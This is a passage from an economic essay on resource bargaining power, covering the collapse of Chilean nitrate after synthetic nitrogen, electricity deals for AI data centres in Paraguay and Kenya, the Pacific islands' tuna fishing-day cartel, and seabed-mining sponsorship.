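After the war the cost did matter. Alejandro Bertrand, a Chilean nitrate expert, put the cost of mined nitrate at about £7 9s a ton at the Chilean dockside and £9 10s on delivery to the buyer, so shipping and related charges added more than a quarter. Nitrate is about one sixth nitrogen, so most of the freight bill paid for moving the other five sixths, and a German factory near its customers could avoid most of this expense. González Miranda and colleagues quote the economist Jorge Ahumada as saying that German producers were selling synthetic nitrogen for less than the mined kind by 1922.

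Bertrand had expected Germany to need an import tariff to protect the new plants from Chilean competition, but it turned out not to need one. The plants had already been paid for during the war, and an owner keeps a plant running as long as the price of its output covers its running costs. Chile was therefore competing against only the running costs of making nitrogen from air.

### Technology or the Depression?

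The date one gives for the nitrate industry's decline depends on what one measures. González Miranda and colleagues argue that the industry's structural crisis began in 1919, and that historians who date it to the Great Depression have confused the industry's decline with the world's. In *From Boom to Bust*, Rodríguez-Morales (2026) treats 1931 as the year of collapse but also tests 1928, when German producers began selling a synthetic version of nitrate itself.

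Chile lost market share early. World nitrogen output rose from 823,000 tons in 1913 to 1,061,000 tons in 1924, while Chile's output fell from 450,000 to 366,000 tons. Other producers took all the growth and some of Chile's existing sales. Chile's exports also became far less stable, falling by two thirds in 1919 and by 60 percent in 1921.

By tonnage, Chile's nitrate industry did well until the Depression. It produced 3.2 million tons in 1929, more than in 1913, according to the German statistical tables in *Internationale Übersichten*. By Cariola Sutter and Sunkel's figures, adjusted for inflation, exports in 1929 were worth only about 4 percent less than in 1913. Synthetic nitrogen had by then ended the industry's growth and Chile's control over the price, but Chile still had most of its old business.

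Nitrate exports then fell by 92 percent between 1929 and 1932. Much of that was due to the Depression, since Chile's copper exports also collapsed, even though copper had no synthetic substitute. Copper exports later recovered, but nitrate exports never regained their earlier level. The nitrate industry employed about 60,000 people in 1925, around 8,000 at the bottom of the slump, and rarely more than 23,000 afterwards. The drop in employment somewhat overstates the permanent loss of business, because newer mines needed fewer workers.

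The two causes also reinforced each other. Harris notes that during the Depression many governments used tariffs and quotas to keep out Chilean nitrate and encourage production at home. They could do this only because their own factories could make a substitute.

### Cartels, cheaper mining and COSACH

Chile's producers had long tried to support the price by limiting sales. González Miranda lists five cartels between 1884 and 1911, with periods of free competition between most of them. They were hard to hold together. In August 1913 producers agreed to cut output by 10 percent for six months, but companies outside the agreement expanded, new works opened, and the year's output still exceeded its target. A new producers' association fixed the price in 1920, and sales briefly boomed. Stocks then piled up in Chile, Europe and the United States, and many works closed.

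In June 1929 Chilean producers set prices jointly with their British and German rivals, and the Germans led the way in cutting them, according to *Three Countries Rule World Nitrate Market*, a news report in Papers Past. A cartel limited to Chile could no longer raise the price for long, because the factories outside it could expand wherever there was coal.

Cheaper mining was more promising, but it came late. The average nitrate content of the ore fell from 26 percent in 1903 to 18 percent in 1910 and about 15 percent in 1930. Most companies still used the Shanks process, which dissolved nitrate in hot water but wasted much of it and worked poorly on low-grade ore. Output per worker fell by a fifth between 1894 and 1920. The industry founded a scientific institute only in 1918.

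In the 1920s the Guggenheims, an American mining family, brought in electric shovels, huge concrete tanks and refrigeration. Their method worked on ore with as little as 8 percent nitrate and cut labor costs by 75 percent and fuel costs by 72 percent, according to Time's *Business & Finance*. But the synthetic product was getting cheaper too, and its producers did not have to ship it from the Pacific.

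The government merged almost the whole industry into one company, COSACH, which began operating in 1931. The state gave up its export duty, a tax on every ton sold, in return for half the shares, so its revenue now depended on profits just as they were disappearing. COSACH also took on heavy debts. Nationalists accused Carlos Ibáñez, the president who had set it up, of selling out to the Guggenheims, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chilean Nitrate Company (COSACH)*. A later president, Arturo Alessandri, abolished it in 1933, and a state sales corporation replaced it the next year. The industry survived, and by the start of the Second World War it had emerged from bankruptcy and was selling fertilizer to American farmers, according to *Fertilizer for Victory*, a business history paper.

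### The cost to the state

Nitrate money had allowed Chile to stop collecting other taxes. It abolished its sales tax in 1884, and after the civil war of 1891 it handed taxes on property, inheritance and farming to the municipalities. The central government then depended on customs duties for about three quarters of its ordinary revenue until 1910.

Chile had some time to prepare for the loss of nitrate revenue. Cariola Sutter and Sunkel's figures show internal taxes rising from $8.6 million in 1920 to $45.9 million in 1929, which is one reason nitrate's share of revenue fell by half over that decade even though exports were holding up. Nitrate duties still collapsed, from $36 million in 1929 to $21 million in 1930, and by 1932 they were about 85 percent below their 1929 level, according to González Miranda and colleagues. But Chile could instead tax paid workers and domestic businesses.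 A poor state under full automation would have a much smaller alternative tax base.

Workers in the north suffered first. In January and early February 1919, ships carried 8,388 unemployed people, most of them Peruvian, away from the nitrate provinces. Strikes there in 1921 and 1925 ended in massacres. Rodríguez-Morales compared the regions after 1931 with weighted averages of other Chilean provinces, chosen to match their earlier development. Industry grew strongly in Santiago and Valparaíso, where the nitrate companies had kept their offices, managers and capital. It did not grow in the mining provinces, which became more dependent on a few industries.

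### Did the monopoly bring on the invention?

Ahumada blamed Germany's search for synthetic nitrogen on the threat of war and the "clumsy policy" of the nitrate monopolies. The second explanation is a version of a common argument that withholding a resource or overcharging for it gives others a reason to invent a substitute.

High nitrate prices must have helped bring about the synthetic substitute. The export duty and the cartels both raised the price, which made it more profitable to recover ammonia from coal and to pay chemists to work on nitrogen. But the duty had been about the same for thirty years when the first synthetic ammonia plant opened, so it does little to explain why the breakthrough came when it did. Fear of running out was another motive. The British chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the Chilean deposits would not last and that chemists had to find a replacement.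 But most people were less worried. Partington and Parker (1922) recalled in *The Nitrogen Industry* that twenty years earlier the supply from Chile and from coal had seemed assured.

The evidence that insecure supply speeds up substitution is much stronger. Germany built its plants quickly because it could not get nitrate at any price. Chile was neutral in the war and wanted to sell, but the British navy cut off the supply, and no change in Chile's tax or cartel policy would have altered that. A seller can lose its market because of where the shipping routes run and who controls them.

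Chile's tax policy probably did more harm after the invention than before it. The export-tax formula set out earlier, with the same long-run elasticities (1.5 for world demand and 3 for rivals' supply), gives a best duty of roughly 32 percent of the price at Chile's 1894 market share, 19 percent at its 1913 share and 10 percent at its 1924 share. The actual duty was about 43 percent in 1894, 30 percent in 1913 and at least 25 percent in 1924, since nitrate never sold for more than $50 a ton after 1922. The elasticities are assumptions, but with any reasonable values the best duty would have fallen as rivals grew, whereas Chile's duty was fixed in pesos.

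Lüders and Wagner likewise conclude that the duty was too high from 1910. Harris doubts that cutting it would have saved the industry, because the companies had invested little for twenty years and might have kept the money. Taxing heavily while the monopoly lasted also had some merit. Chile collected almost $1 billion in duties between 1880 and 1930, and a lower tax would not have stopped Germany from building its plants in wartime.

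### Why copper kept its value

Copper has also had many substitutes. Aluminium replaced it in most overhead power lines, optical fibre in long-distance telephone cables and plastic in many water pipes. But the world uses far more copper now than it did when the nitrate industry collapsed.

Nitrogen is abundant but difficult to convert into a usable form, and Chile's deposits were valuable because they held it already converted. Once chemists could do the conversion with coal and air, they could make exactly the same compound. One difference with copper is that the element itself is scarce, and no chemical process can make more of it. Substitutes for copper have to be different materials, usually with some drawback. An aluminium cable, for instance, has to be thicker to carry the same current.

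Copper also has many separate uses, and each needs its own substitute, whereas ammonia could replace Chilean nitrate in both fertilizer and explosives. Cobalt is also an element, but by this test it is in a weaker position than copper, because most of it goes into batteries and cobalt-free batteries already exist.

The comparison with copper does not show whether withholding was to blame, because no country has ever controlled copper as Chile controlled nitrate. Copper buyers who disliked one seller could usually go to another, so they had less reason to look for a substitute. If AI makes energy and chemical research much cheaper, the minerals most exposed to substitution will probably be those that, like nitrate, are valued for a function that a manufactured product could serve.

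## Electricity sites for data centres in Paraguay and Kenya

A poor state with a big river or a hot volcanic field may attract data centres because power is expensive to send over long distances and data is cheap to send, so a company may take its machines to the power. The state should still have little to bargain with by the test that separated nitrate from copper, because electricity from a gas turbine in Texas is a perfect substitute for electricity from a dam in Paraguay. Paraguay and Kenya have both tried to attract AI companies with their power. By late 2026 Paraguay had signed its first large contract, and Kenya's main project had stalled.

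### What ties a data centre to a place

A data centre needs steady power, cooling, fibre-optic links, permits, and a government that will not interfere with it. Power limits where it can be built the most, because a large AI centre uses hundreds of megawatts (MW) and a utility can take years to build the lines and substations to supply that much.

Data centres are becoming less dependent on water. Many cool their chips by evaporating it, but Microsoft now pumps the same water around a closed loop. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says its AI data centers consume less water*, reported that the company's chief executive compared the amount used to that of a single restaurant. Fibre links matter most for services that must respond quickly to people nearby, and less for training a model, which takes weeks and can happen far from any customer. Permits and political safety depend more on the state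 than on the plot of land, so a government can improve them by changing its laws. Data centres in orbit would need no land, if they ever became cheap enough.

### How much a cheap site saves

Published figures for a project at Yguazú, in eastern Paraguay, allow a rough estimate. *Araico pagaría a la ANDE US$ 45 MWh* (Bogarín, 2026) reports that the Paraguayan company Araico announced a $12 billion investment in a centre that would use 280 MW. The initial electricity price is $48 per megawatt-hour (MWh), according to *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA* (Ríos, 2026). The table assumes that two thirds of the money buys chips that last five years, and the rest buys buildings and electrical equipment that last twenty. It also assumes that the centre always runs at full power and that investors want a 10 percent annual return on the money still tied up, which averages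 half the original sum.

| Cost | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Chips | 1,600 |
| Buildings and electrical equipment | 200 |
| Return to investors | 600 |
| Electricity | 118 |

Electricity is about 5 percent of the total. If the company spends half of what it announced, the share is still only 9 percent.

A site's owner can charge no more than the buyer would pay at the next best site. At a price of $48 per MWh, the Paraguayan site saves the company $29 million a year if power at the next best site costs $60, $78 million if it costs $80, and $128 million if it costs $100. These sums matter to a poor country, but they are only 1 to 5 percent of the company's costs, and small disadvantages can cancel them. If machines stand idle 1 percent of the time, the company loses $24 million a year, as much as if every MWh cost almost $10 more.

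For a data centre, getting power quickly is worth much more than getting it cheaply. Each month that delivered chips wait for power costs about $200 million, which would pay for more than a year and a half of electricity. A state that can connect a large customer at once could therefore charge well above the ordinary price of power for as long as utilities elsewhere have long queues.

### Itaipu and its one big customer

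Paraguay's power comes mostly from Itaipu, a 14,000 MW dam on the Paraná River that it shares with Brazil. Under their 1973 treaty, each country owns half the electricity but must let the other buy whatever it does not use, and neither may sell to anyone else. Paraguay has used only a small part of its share for most of the time since the dam opened, so Brazil has bought the rest without competition.

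Brazil pays the dam's tariff, plus compensation to Paraguay, for the power Paraguay gives up. Canese and Canese (2026), in *Las electro intensivas*, put the total at $50 per MWh. Both are engineers who campaign for higher prices, and Ricardo Canese helped negotiate a 2009 agreement under which Brazil roughly tripled the compensation. They estimate that replacing the power would cost Brazil at least $100 per MWh with oil at $55 a barrel, and close to $200 at the oil prices that followed the outbreak of war in Iran.

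With oil at $55, the Nash formula would give about the same price. Paraguay's fallback is close to zero, because water it cannot use or sell runs past the turbines, so an equal split of the $100 would give it $50. The match is partly luck, because the treaty's rules set the price, and much of the $50 covers the dam's own costs. Those rules also prevented Paraguay from gaining when the power became worth more to Brazil. Argentina is in a similar position at Yacyretá, a dam it shares with Paraguay. The two countries raised the tariff there from $17 to $28 in 2025 (MercoPress, 2025), and Canese and Canese put the full export price at $40.

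The financial terms of the Itaipu treaty came up for review in 2023, fifty years after it was signed and just after the dam's construction debt was paid off. Brazil, the main buyer, wanted a lower tariff, and Paraguay wanted to keep it high. In 2024 they agreed on a compromise rate until the end of 2026, after which the tariff would cover only running costs. Paraguay suspended talks on a permanent settlement in April 2025, after reports that Brazil's intelligence agency had spied on its officials.

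A domestic buyer gives Paraguay an alternative to selling its power to Brazil, since the treaty lets each country use its own share as it likes. *US shoutout puts spotlight on Itaipú potential* (2025) reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, recommended Paraguay's hydropower for AI when he testified to the Senate.

### From bitcoin to AI

Cryptocurrency miners were the first large buyers of the surplus. Their computers compete to earn new coins, and electricity is most of their running cost, so they look for cheap power and cannot pay much for it. In 2022 the state utility, ANDE, created a special tariff for them, 6 to 58 percent above existing rates, according to the news site CriptoNoticias. ANDE later raised the rates by up to 16 percent, and CriptoNoticias reported that the industry was alarmed. Canese and Canese calculate that large miners pay an average of $44 per MWh.

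An AI company can pay far more, because electricity is a small part of its costs, but the government began by offering a discount. The Asunción Times' *Paraguay Launches Preferential AI Electricity Rates* reports that a January 2026 decree promised AI and cloud companies a stable price in dollars for up to 15 years, adjusted for US inflation, and excluded cryptocurrency miners. A former ANDE manager warned that underpricing electricity for such large customers could force hidden subsidies, and the utility's workers protested across the country, according to MercoPress' *Paraguay courts AI data centers and green hydrogen with discounted power rates* (2026). New decrees replaced the January ones in April, but Canese and Canese report that these still set prices of only $25 to $45 for most large users.

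Projects followed quickly, though most were only promises. The company X8 Cloud asked for its own tariff and for contracts of 30 to 50 years, according to The Asunción Times' *AI Data Centre Paraguay Project Becomes Country's Biggest-Ever Foreign Investment*. The Rio Times reported that in May 2026 the presidents of Paraguay and Taiwan announced a large AI centre that their governments would fund equally. Taiwan is to provide $200 million, and the centre would start at 10 MW by the end of 2027, according to Nearshore Americas' *Taiwan Backs Paraguay's AI Data Center Push*. Taiwan has a reason to pay besides electricity, since Paraguay is its only diplomatic ally in South America.

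Araico's project got furthest. In October 2026 the American developer Crusoe said it would build its first Latin American data centre with Araico and start operating it in mid-2027, according to ABC Color's *La 'fábrica de IA' Crusoe construirá en Paraguay un centro de datos* (2026). Bogarín (2026) complained in *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA* that the Paraguayan public heard about the deal from the US State Department before ANDE had disclosed anything about its contract. The industry minister then confirmed the $48 price, which rises each year by 2.5 percent or by US inflation. Araico had said that a similar formula, starting at $45, would take the price above $70, but an increase that only matches inflation does not raise the real price.

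González (2026) reported in *ANDE recibiría unos US$ 10 millones mensuales* that ANDE's president expects about $10 million a month from the centre once it is fully running. This fits the estimate above, but it is revenue, not profit. When ANDE keeps a MWh for use in Paraguay, it pays the Itaipu tariff itself and the country gives up Brazil's compensation. On Canese and Canese's figures, the power therefore costs about $50 per MWh before transmission, so Paraguay would be losing money at $48. The lower tariff planned for 2027 should change that, and may explain why ANDE accepted the price.

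Paraguay could probably have asked for more. If the buyer's next best site costs $80 per MWh and Paraguay can get $50 from Brazil, splitting the difference equally gives a price of $65, which would bring in $42 million a year more than $48 does. *Ingenieros de la ANDE piden concurso para dar energía* (Bogarín, 2026) reports that ANDE's own engineers want it to sell blocks of power by sealed bid, and that they calculate $60 per MWh on 700 MW would raise an extra $98 million a year. That figure implies a comparison with the miners' $44, and the gain over Araico's $48 would be about $74 million.

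An auction looks more attractive now that power is running short. Bogarín (2026) reports in *Piden 6.000 MW y quedan 464* that companies have asked ANDE for about 6,000 MW, and that ANDE has about 464 MW left after the Araico contract. Requests are easy to make, so many of them may not be serious. ANDE now wants applicants to have audited accounts, certified facilities and a contract with a world-class customer. Those conditions should exclude speculators, but they don't show how much the remaining companies would pay.

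Paraguay's own demand is growing too. Canese and Canese say it grew 14.4 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, mostly because of electricity-hungry companies, and expect the surplus to end between 2028 and 2030. ANDE, the national utility, had earlier expected it to last until about 2039. Chamorro (2026), in *Paraguay, entre vender energía y exportar capacidad de cómputo*, also sets investors' interest against rising domestic demand and the limits of the grid. Once the surplus is gone, ANDE will have to replace every MWh promised to a data centre. A vice minister told Strategic Energy that new solar plants could supply power at $50 to $60 per MWh. Canese and Canese say it would cost at least $100, because solar plants need batteries to supply power through the night.

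They also estimate that low tariffs on 2,250 MW will cost the country $26 billion over 15 years. That is $89 per MWh on top of what the companies pay, so they value the power at about three times the tariff. This is probably too high, but the tariffs will still cost the country money if the state has fixed the price for 15 years and its electricity surplus ends in four.

Even a much better price would not replace the income of a whole population. If ANDE could supply all 6,000 MW at $48 per MWh, it would take in about $2.5 billion a year, or 5 percent of Paraguay's national income in 2025. Canese and Canese object that miners and data centres provide 500 times fewer jobs per unit of power than the rest of the economy. Under full automation that objection would matter little, because other uses of the power would provide hardly any jobs either. Price would then be nearly the only consideration.

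### Kenya's geothermal project

Kenya has hot rock close to the surface at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, where wells bring up steam that drives turbines day and night. In March 2024 the Abu Dhabi company G42 signed a memorandum with a local firm, EcoCloud, for a data centre that would start at 100 MW and grow to 1,000 MW, according to the Kenyan presidency's *Kenya, UAE Companies Sign MoU on Mega Data Centre*. Two months later Microsoft joined G42 in a $1 billion plan for Olkaria, also starting at 100 MW, Zawya reported. The plan was a letter of intent, and the two-year construction period would begin only once the parties signed definitive agreements, according to the announcement in HapaKenya (2024).

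The site lies in a 342-hectare industrial park owned by KenGen, Kenya's state-controlled power company. The state was to contribute land, terms for buying power and help with regulation. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) asked whether Microsoft and G42 would pay the same land rates and rents as ordinary businesses.

President William Ruto blamed the delay on electricity. He said that the data centre would need 1,000 MW when the whole country had 2,300 MW, and that Kenya was already cutting off some customers between 5 and 10 pm, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. This explains why Kenya could not build the full project, but the first phase needed only about 4 percent of the country's power, so the shortage does not explain why the project didn't start. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B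 Microsoft data center* (2026) pointed out that Ruto was also trying to win support for a $38 billion infrastructure programme.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gives a more convincing reason. According to people familiar with the talks, Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya's government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and the talks broke down when it could not promise enough. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that Kenyan businesses alone would not buy enough computing to justify the investment. The government's budget was tight, and the Treasury had already refused to approve funding for the project.

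So the companies wanted Kenya as a customer at least as much as they wanted its geothermal power. A data centre that trains models for clients abroad can be built wherever power is available, but the one at Olkaria was meant to serve East African governments and businesses, so its value depended on what they could spend. Kenya's grid was a further drawback. According to Khusoko, customers lost power almost four times a month on average, compared with the regulator's target of about two.

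Microsoft also had good alternatives. It announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa in April 2026. The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026) reported that in June Microsoft and the oil company Chevron announced plans for a gas-fired plant of up to 2,670 MW in Texas to supply Microsoft's data centres. That plant would produce more power than Ruto said all of Kenya had.

Kenyan officials deny the project is dead. Kenya's technology envoy said people had misread Ruto's remarks (Lusige 2026, *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*). Another official said the project's scale "still requires some structuring" (Jaiswal 2026, Reuters). In September, Whitehead (2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*) still called the project Microsoft's most stalled in Africa. By November, a fertiliser company was planning a plant in the same park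 (Maina, *Firm to build geothermal-powered fertiliser plant at Olkaria Energy Park*), so KenGen has at least one other use for the steam.

Amaco, a Greek company, has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid (Whitehead 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). It would run on liquefied natural gas (Wanzala, *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*). If Amaco builds it, Kenya would still control the permits and the land, but the project would bring it no income from its geothermal heat.

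### Energy with money behind it

The United Arab Emirates, G42's home country, has both cheap energy and the money to buy chips. It is building a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5,000 MW, with OpenAI as an early customer, and its state funds own shares in AI companies. A state with both energy and money doesn't need a foreign investor to choose its site, and it can wait for a better offer. It can also earn the return on the chips, which in the Paraguayan estimate is several times the electricity bill. Saudi Arabia is attempting something similar through a state-owned company, Humain.

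Rich Gulf states still depend on the United States for AI chips. The best ones are American designs, and the United States approved direct sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain only in November 2025, with security conditions. By then the Emirates had promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. War has also made the Gulf a riskier place to keep expensive machines.

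### Does the bargain shift once the centre is built?

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in 1971, when governments were taking over foreign-owned mines and oil fields. Zambia and Chile took control of their copper mines around then. A company cannot move a finished data centre, just as it cannot move a mine or an Indonesian nickel plant, so the host government should gain the same leverage over it.

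In the Yguazú estimate, the buildings and electrical equipment cost about $400 million a year, half of it wear and half return to investors. A company that left would have to pay for them again elsewhere, so in principle Paraguay could add charges approaching $400 million a year before leaving made sense. That is about five times what the site saves a company whose next best power costs $80.

That leverage is hard to use because the chips lose most of their value within about five years. The company can run the old ones until they wear out and install the next set in another country. It might still do better to stay and pay the higher charge, but only if it trusted the government not to raise the charge again once another $8 billion of chips had arrived. It can also move the computing work to another centre almost immediately over the fibre links. Full automation would weaken the host's position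 further if machines could put up a replacement building in weeks.

Investors also protect themselves by building in stages, because they can cancel the later stages if the government imposes worse terms on the first. Araico planned to start with 6 MW out of 280, Taiwan's centre starts at 10 MW, and Olkaria was to start at a tenth of its full size.

The host country may end up tied to a data centre project that the company can leave. In Paraguay, ANDE has to reserve power and strengthen its grid for customers who might go, and *Paraguay se enchufa a la carrera de la IA* (Ruiz Díaz, 2026) treats who pays for this as one of the main lessons from other countries. The guarantee Microsoft wanted from Kenya would have gone further, because the government would have had to pay for computing whether or not anyone used it.

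Paraguay would gain little by taking over Araico's data centre in Yguazú. The centre's engineers and power are Paraguayan, but its technology modules are imported (Bogarín 2026, *Data Center de Araico en Yguazú*). The most capable AI models are also foreign, and their owners can withdraw access.

The US government can cut off the supply of chips as well. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could import, then announced in May that it would scrap the rule. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A host country therefore cannot freely make American and Chinese customers compete for its land and electricity. If it seized a data centre and the US refused it new chips, it would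 have only the building, the power line and machines that lose about a fifth of their value every year.

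## Tuna licences and seabed mining in the Pacific islands

Paraguay and Kenya each dealt with data-centre companies alone, but eight Pacific island states sell access to their tuna jointly, and by 2024 this earned them about three times as much as in 2010. Some of the same governments have also tried to make money from seabed minerals outside their own waters, where their legal rights are much weaker. Nauru, an island of about 12,000 people, does both. In 2026 it changed its official name to Naoero, the form used in its own language, according to ABC News' *Nauru, the world's 3rd-smallest country, changes its name to Naoero* (2026).

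### How the islands sell fishing days

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), named after a 1982 treaty, are eight states: Nauru, Kiribati, Tuvalu, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia. About 80 percent of the skipjack caught in the western and central Pacific comes from their exclusive economic zones. Skipjack is the main tuna for canning. Purse seiners, large boats that surround a school with a net and draw the bottom closed, catch most of it. The western and central Pacific as a whole supplied 49 percent of the world's tuna catch in 2025, according to *WCPO Tuna Fisheries* (Vidal, Ruaia and Heather, 2026).

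The islands used to sell annual licences. Their Vessel Day Scheme, which PNA (2010) dates to 1 December 2007, sells days of fishing instead, although members took several years to adopt it fully. Under the current rules, set out in PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), the members agree each year how many days purse seiners may fish in all their zones combined during the following year, then divide the total among themselves. The total has been 44,033 days since 2017. The formula for dividing it is secret, but Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026) says it depends on how much tuna each zone holds and how much fishing was done there in the past.

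Each government sells its fishing days to foreign fleets for at least $8,000 each. A boat 50 to 80 metres long uses one day for every day it fishes, a longer boat uses one and a half days, and a shorter boat uses half a day. Any two members can transfer days to each other, and several can pool them. Unused days expire at the end of the year. A member that oversells loses the excess from its next allowance, or 120 percent of it if the excess is 100 days or more.

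Every boat must report its position by satellite at least once an hour. If the transmitter fails, the crew must send reports every four hours, or put away the gear and go straight to port if it cannot. The crew also reports its catch electronically each day, and an observer sails on every trip. A boat must be on a common register to fish in any of the eight zones, so one that breaks the rules can lose access to all of them at once if no member objects to its removal.

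### What the days have earned

The members' combined revenue rose from $160 million in 2010 to $502 million in 2024. National Fisherman's *Pacific tuna fleet sticks to fishing days* reported PNA's claim of a larger increase, over 500 percent in six years, which implies a lower starting point. If all the 2024 revenue came from purse seiners and the members sold every available fishing day, the average price was about $11,400 a day, well above the minimum.

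Kiribati earned less than A$50 million a year from fishing licences before 2011 and A$210 million in 2024. The table shows why selling fishing days suits a government better than taking a share of the catch. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Tuna caught in Kiribati's waters (tons) | Value of catch | Kiribati's share | Licence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 690,000 | $1,030 million | 15.4% | $159 million |
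| 2020 | 354,000 | $535 million | 26.5% | $142 million |
| 2021 | 356,000 | $528 million | 23.4% | $124 million |
| 2022 | 238,000 | $448 million | 21.4% | $96 million |
| 2023 | 590,000 | $1,143 million | 12.7% | $145 million |
| 2024 | 260,000 | $444 million | 29.8% | $132 million |

In 2024 the catch fell by more than half, but Kiribati's revenue fell by less than a tenth. The fleets had paid for time at sea, so they carried most of the risk of not finding fish. Kiribati's share of the rent must be higher than its share of the catch's total value, because the fleets also have to pay for fuel, crews and boats out of that value.

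Rising fish prices explain some of the early gain in access revenue, since skipjack was expensive in the early 2010s, but not why the revenue lasted. By Vidal and colleagues' figures, the region's skipjack catch was worth $3.8 billion in 2013 and $2.7 billion in 2025, yet access revenue did not fall with it.

From about 2014, fishing licences supplied more than 70 percent of Kiribati's government revenue, reaching close to 80 percent in 2015. The share has since dropped as taxes and investment income have grown. For 2026, the government budgeted for total revenue of A$409 million (Republic of Kiribati 2026). The fisheries report projects licence revenue 2 percent above its 2024 level, which would be about half of total revenue. Of the sites and minerals discussed so far, only Chile's nitrate at its peak mattered as much to a government's budget.

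### Why the cartel has held

The tuna states have held their cartel together for almost two decades, whereas Chile's nitrate cartels kept breaking up. One reason is that the tuna states lose very little by withholding their tuna, because uncaught fish stay in the sea and breed instead of piling up like Congo's unsold cobalt.

Cheating on quantity is also hard, because a central office counts every boat's days by satellite. A member could still secretly sell its days too cheaply, and the temptation is strongest when the fish are elsewhere and the days are about to expire. Skipjack move east towards Kiribati during El Niño, the warm phase of a Pacific climate cycle, and west during La Niña, the opposite phase. In November 2025, under La Niña, Papua New Guinea, Micronesia and Solomon Islands together had 71 percent of the catch (PNA 2026). A member with few fish can transfer its days to a member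 whose waters are full of tuna, so it can share in the good season without undercutting anyone.

The buyers compete with one another. Chinese, Korean and Taiwanese fleets supplied two thirds of Kiribati's licence revenue between 2020 and 2024, and none supplied more than 26 percent, so Kiribati could do without one of them for a while. The European Union refused to accept the day scheme for its boats, and talks stalled from 2017 until it agreed in 2023. American boat owners held out for less time. In 2015 they agreed to pay $12,600 a day, up from $9,380, for fewer days, according to Saving Seafood. Early in 2016 many of them said they could not afford it. The islands withheld their licences, and the boats lost weeks of fishing before the two sides settled on a smaller number of days.

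The fishing nations have also accepted the limit in law. They sit with the islands on the WCPFC, the commission that manages tuna in the region, and its rules hold purse seine fishing in PNA waters to 2010 levels. New Zealand pressed the islands to sell fishing rights by the ton instead of by the day, but the islands voted unanimously to keep their scheme.

Acting together has not let the islands raise the price indefinitely. At a July 2026 meeting reported by the regional news agency PINA (2026), fisheries ministers noted that government revenue from purse seiners had grown quickly and had been stable since 2017. The American dispute suggests that by then the price was already close to what some fleets could pay.

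The United States government has agreed to give Pacific island states $60 million a year for ten years under a fisheries treaty, almost three times the earlier amount, according to Scoop's *Forum Leaders Updated On Pacific Fisheries And Security Cooperation To Protect Tuna*. The treaty text published by the New Zealand Parliament allots American boats 500 fishing days in Kiribati's zone and 2,720 in the scheme's other zones. Over those 3,220 days, the government's payment averages more than $18,000 a day, and the boat owners pay for their days as well. That is hard to justify by the value of the tuna, so Washington presumably also wants good relations with governments that China is courting. Its payments depend on politics, and the one for 2024 arrived late.

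### Warmer water and better boats

Rising sea temperatures will probably move skipjack east permanently, out of many of the islands' zones and into the high seas, where no coastal state can charge for access. Johann Bell and colleagues estimated in *Nature Sustainability* in 2021 that, if emissions stay very high, purse seine catches in the waters of ten Pacific island states would be about 20 percent lower by 2050. The states would together lose about $90 million a year in access fees (range $40 million to $140 million). That $90 million is 18 percent of what PNA members earned in 2024. The estimated loss was much smaller under lower emissions.

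These estimates assume that fees fall in line with the catch. Kiribati's experience in 2024 shows that fees don't always do so in a single bad year, but a fleet that expects poor fishing every year will offer less for a day's fishing. The islands want the commission to share out tuna on the basis of coastal zones. If they could fix their shares before the fish move, they might be able to keep charging for fish that later leave their waters. The fishing nations would have to agree to this and give up free access.

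Economic conditions already look worse. An index by Vidal and colleagues, which combines catch rates, fish prices and fuel costs, stood at 80 for purse seining in 2025, against a twenty-year average of 100. The ministers who met in 2026 were also worried about the war in the Middle East. Fuel is one of a fleet's main costs, and money spent on it cannot go towards fishing days.

Better sonar and fish-finding software let a boat catch more in a day, which makes each fishing day worth more but puts more pressure on the stock. Members can respond to this increase, termed "effort creep" in the scheme's rules, by limiting boat size, storage or the floating devices that attract fish. Under full automation, crewless boats would be cheaper to run, so the islands could charge more per day. But they would also suit poachers, and the islands have few patrol vessels and rely heavily on Australia, New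 Zealand, France and the United States for surveillance. Tuna also has substitutes, including chicken, and cell-grown fish could become another.

### What a sponsoring state sells

No state owns the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority, a Jamaica-based body with about 170 members, is in charge of mining them. Companies mostly want nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie loose on the seabed and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, at depths of more than 4,000 metres.

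A company needs a contract from the Authority as well as a sponsoring state. The way the Authority divides the seabed makes a developing country's sponsorship worth more than a rich country's. An applicant from a rich country has to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority can set aside half of it for developing countries or for its own future mining company. A foreign investor with a subsidiary in Nauru can therefore get ground that someone else has already surveyed. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) received such an area in 2011, and a company sponsored by Tonga received another in 2012. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, now owns both companies.

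Nauru worried at first that an accident might bankrupt it. At its suggestion, the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal what a sponsor has to do. The chamber answered in February 2011 that a sponsor must pass suitable laws, supervise the company with due diligence and apply a precautionary approach. A sponsor has to pay for damage only if its own failure to meet these duties caused it. The chamber held poor states to the same standard as rich ones because it feared that companies would otherwise look for sponsors with weak rules.

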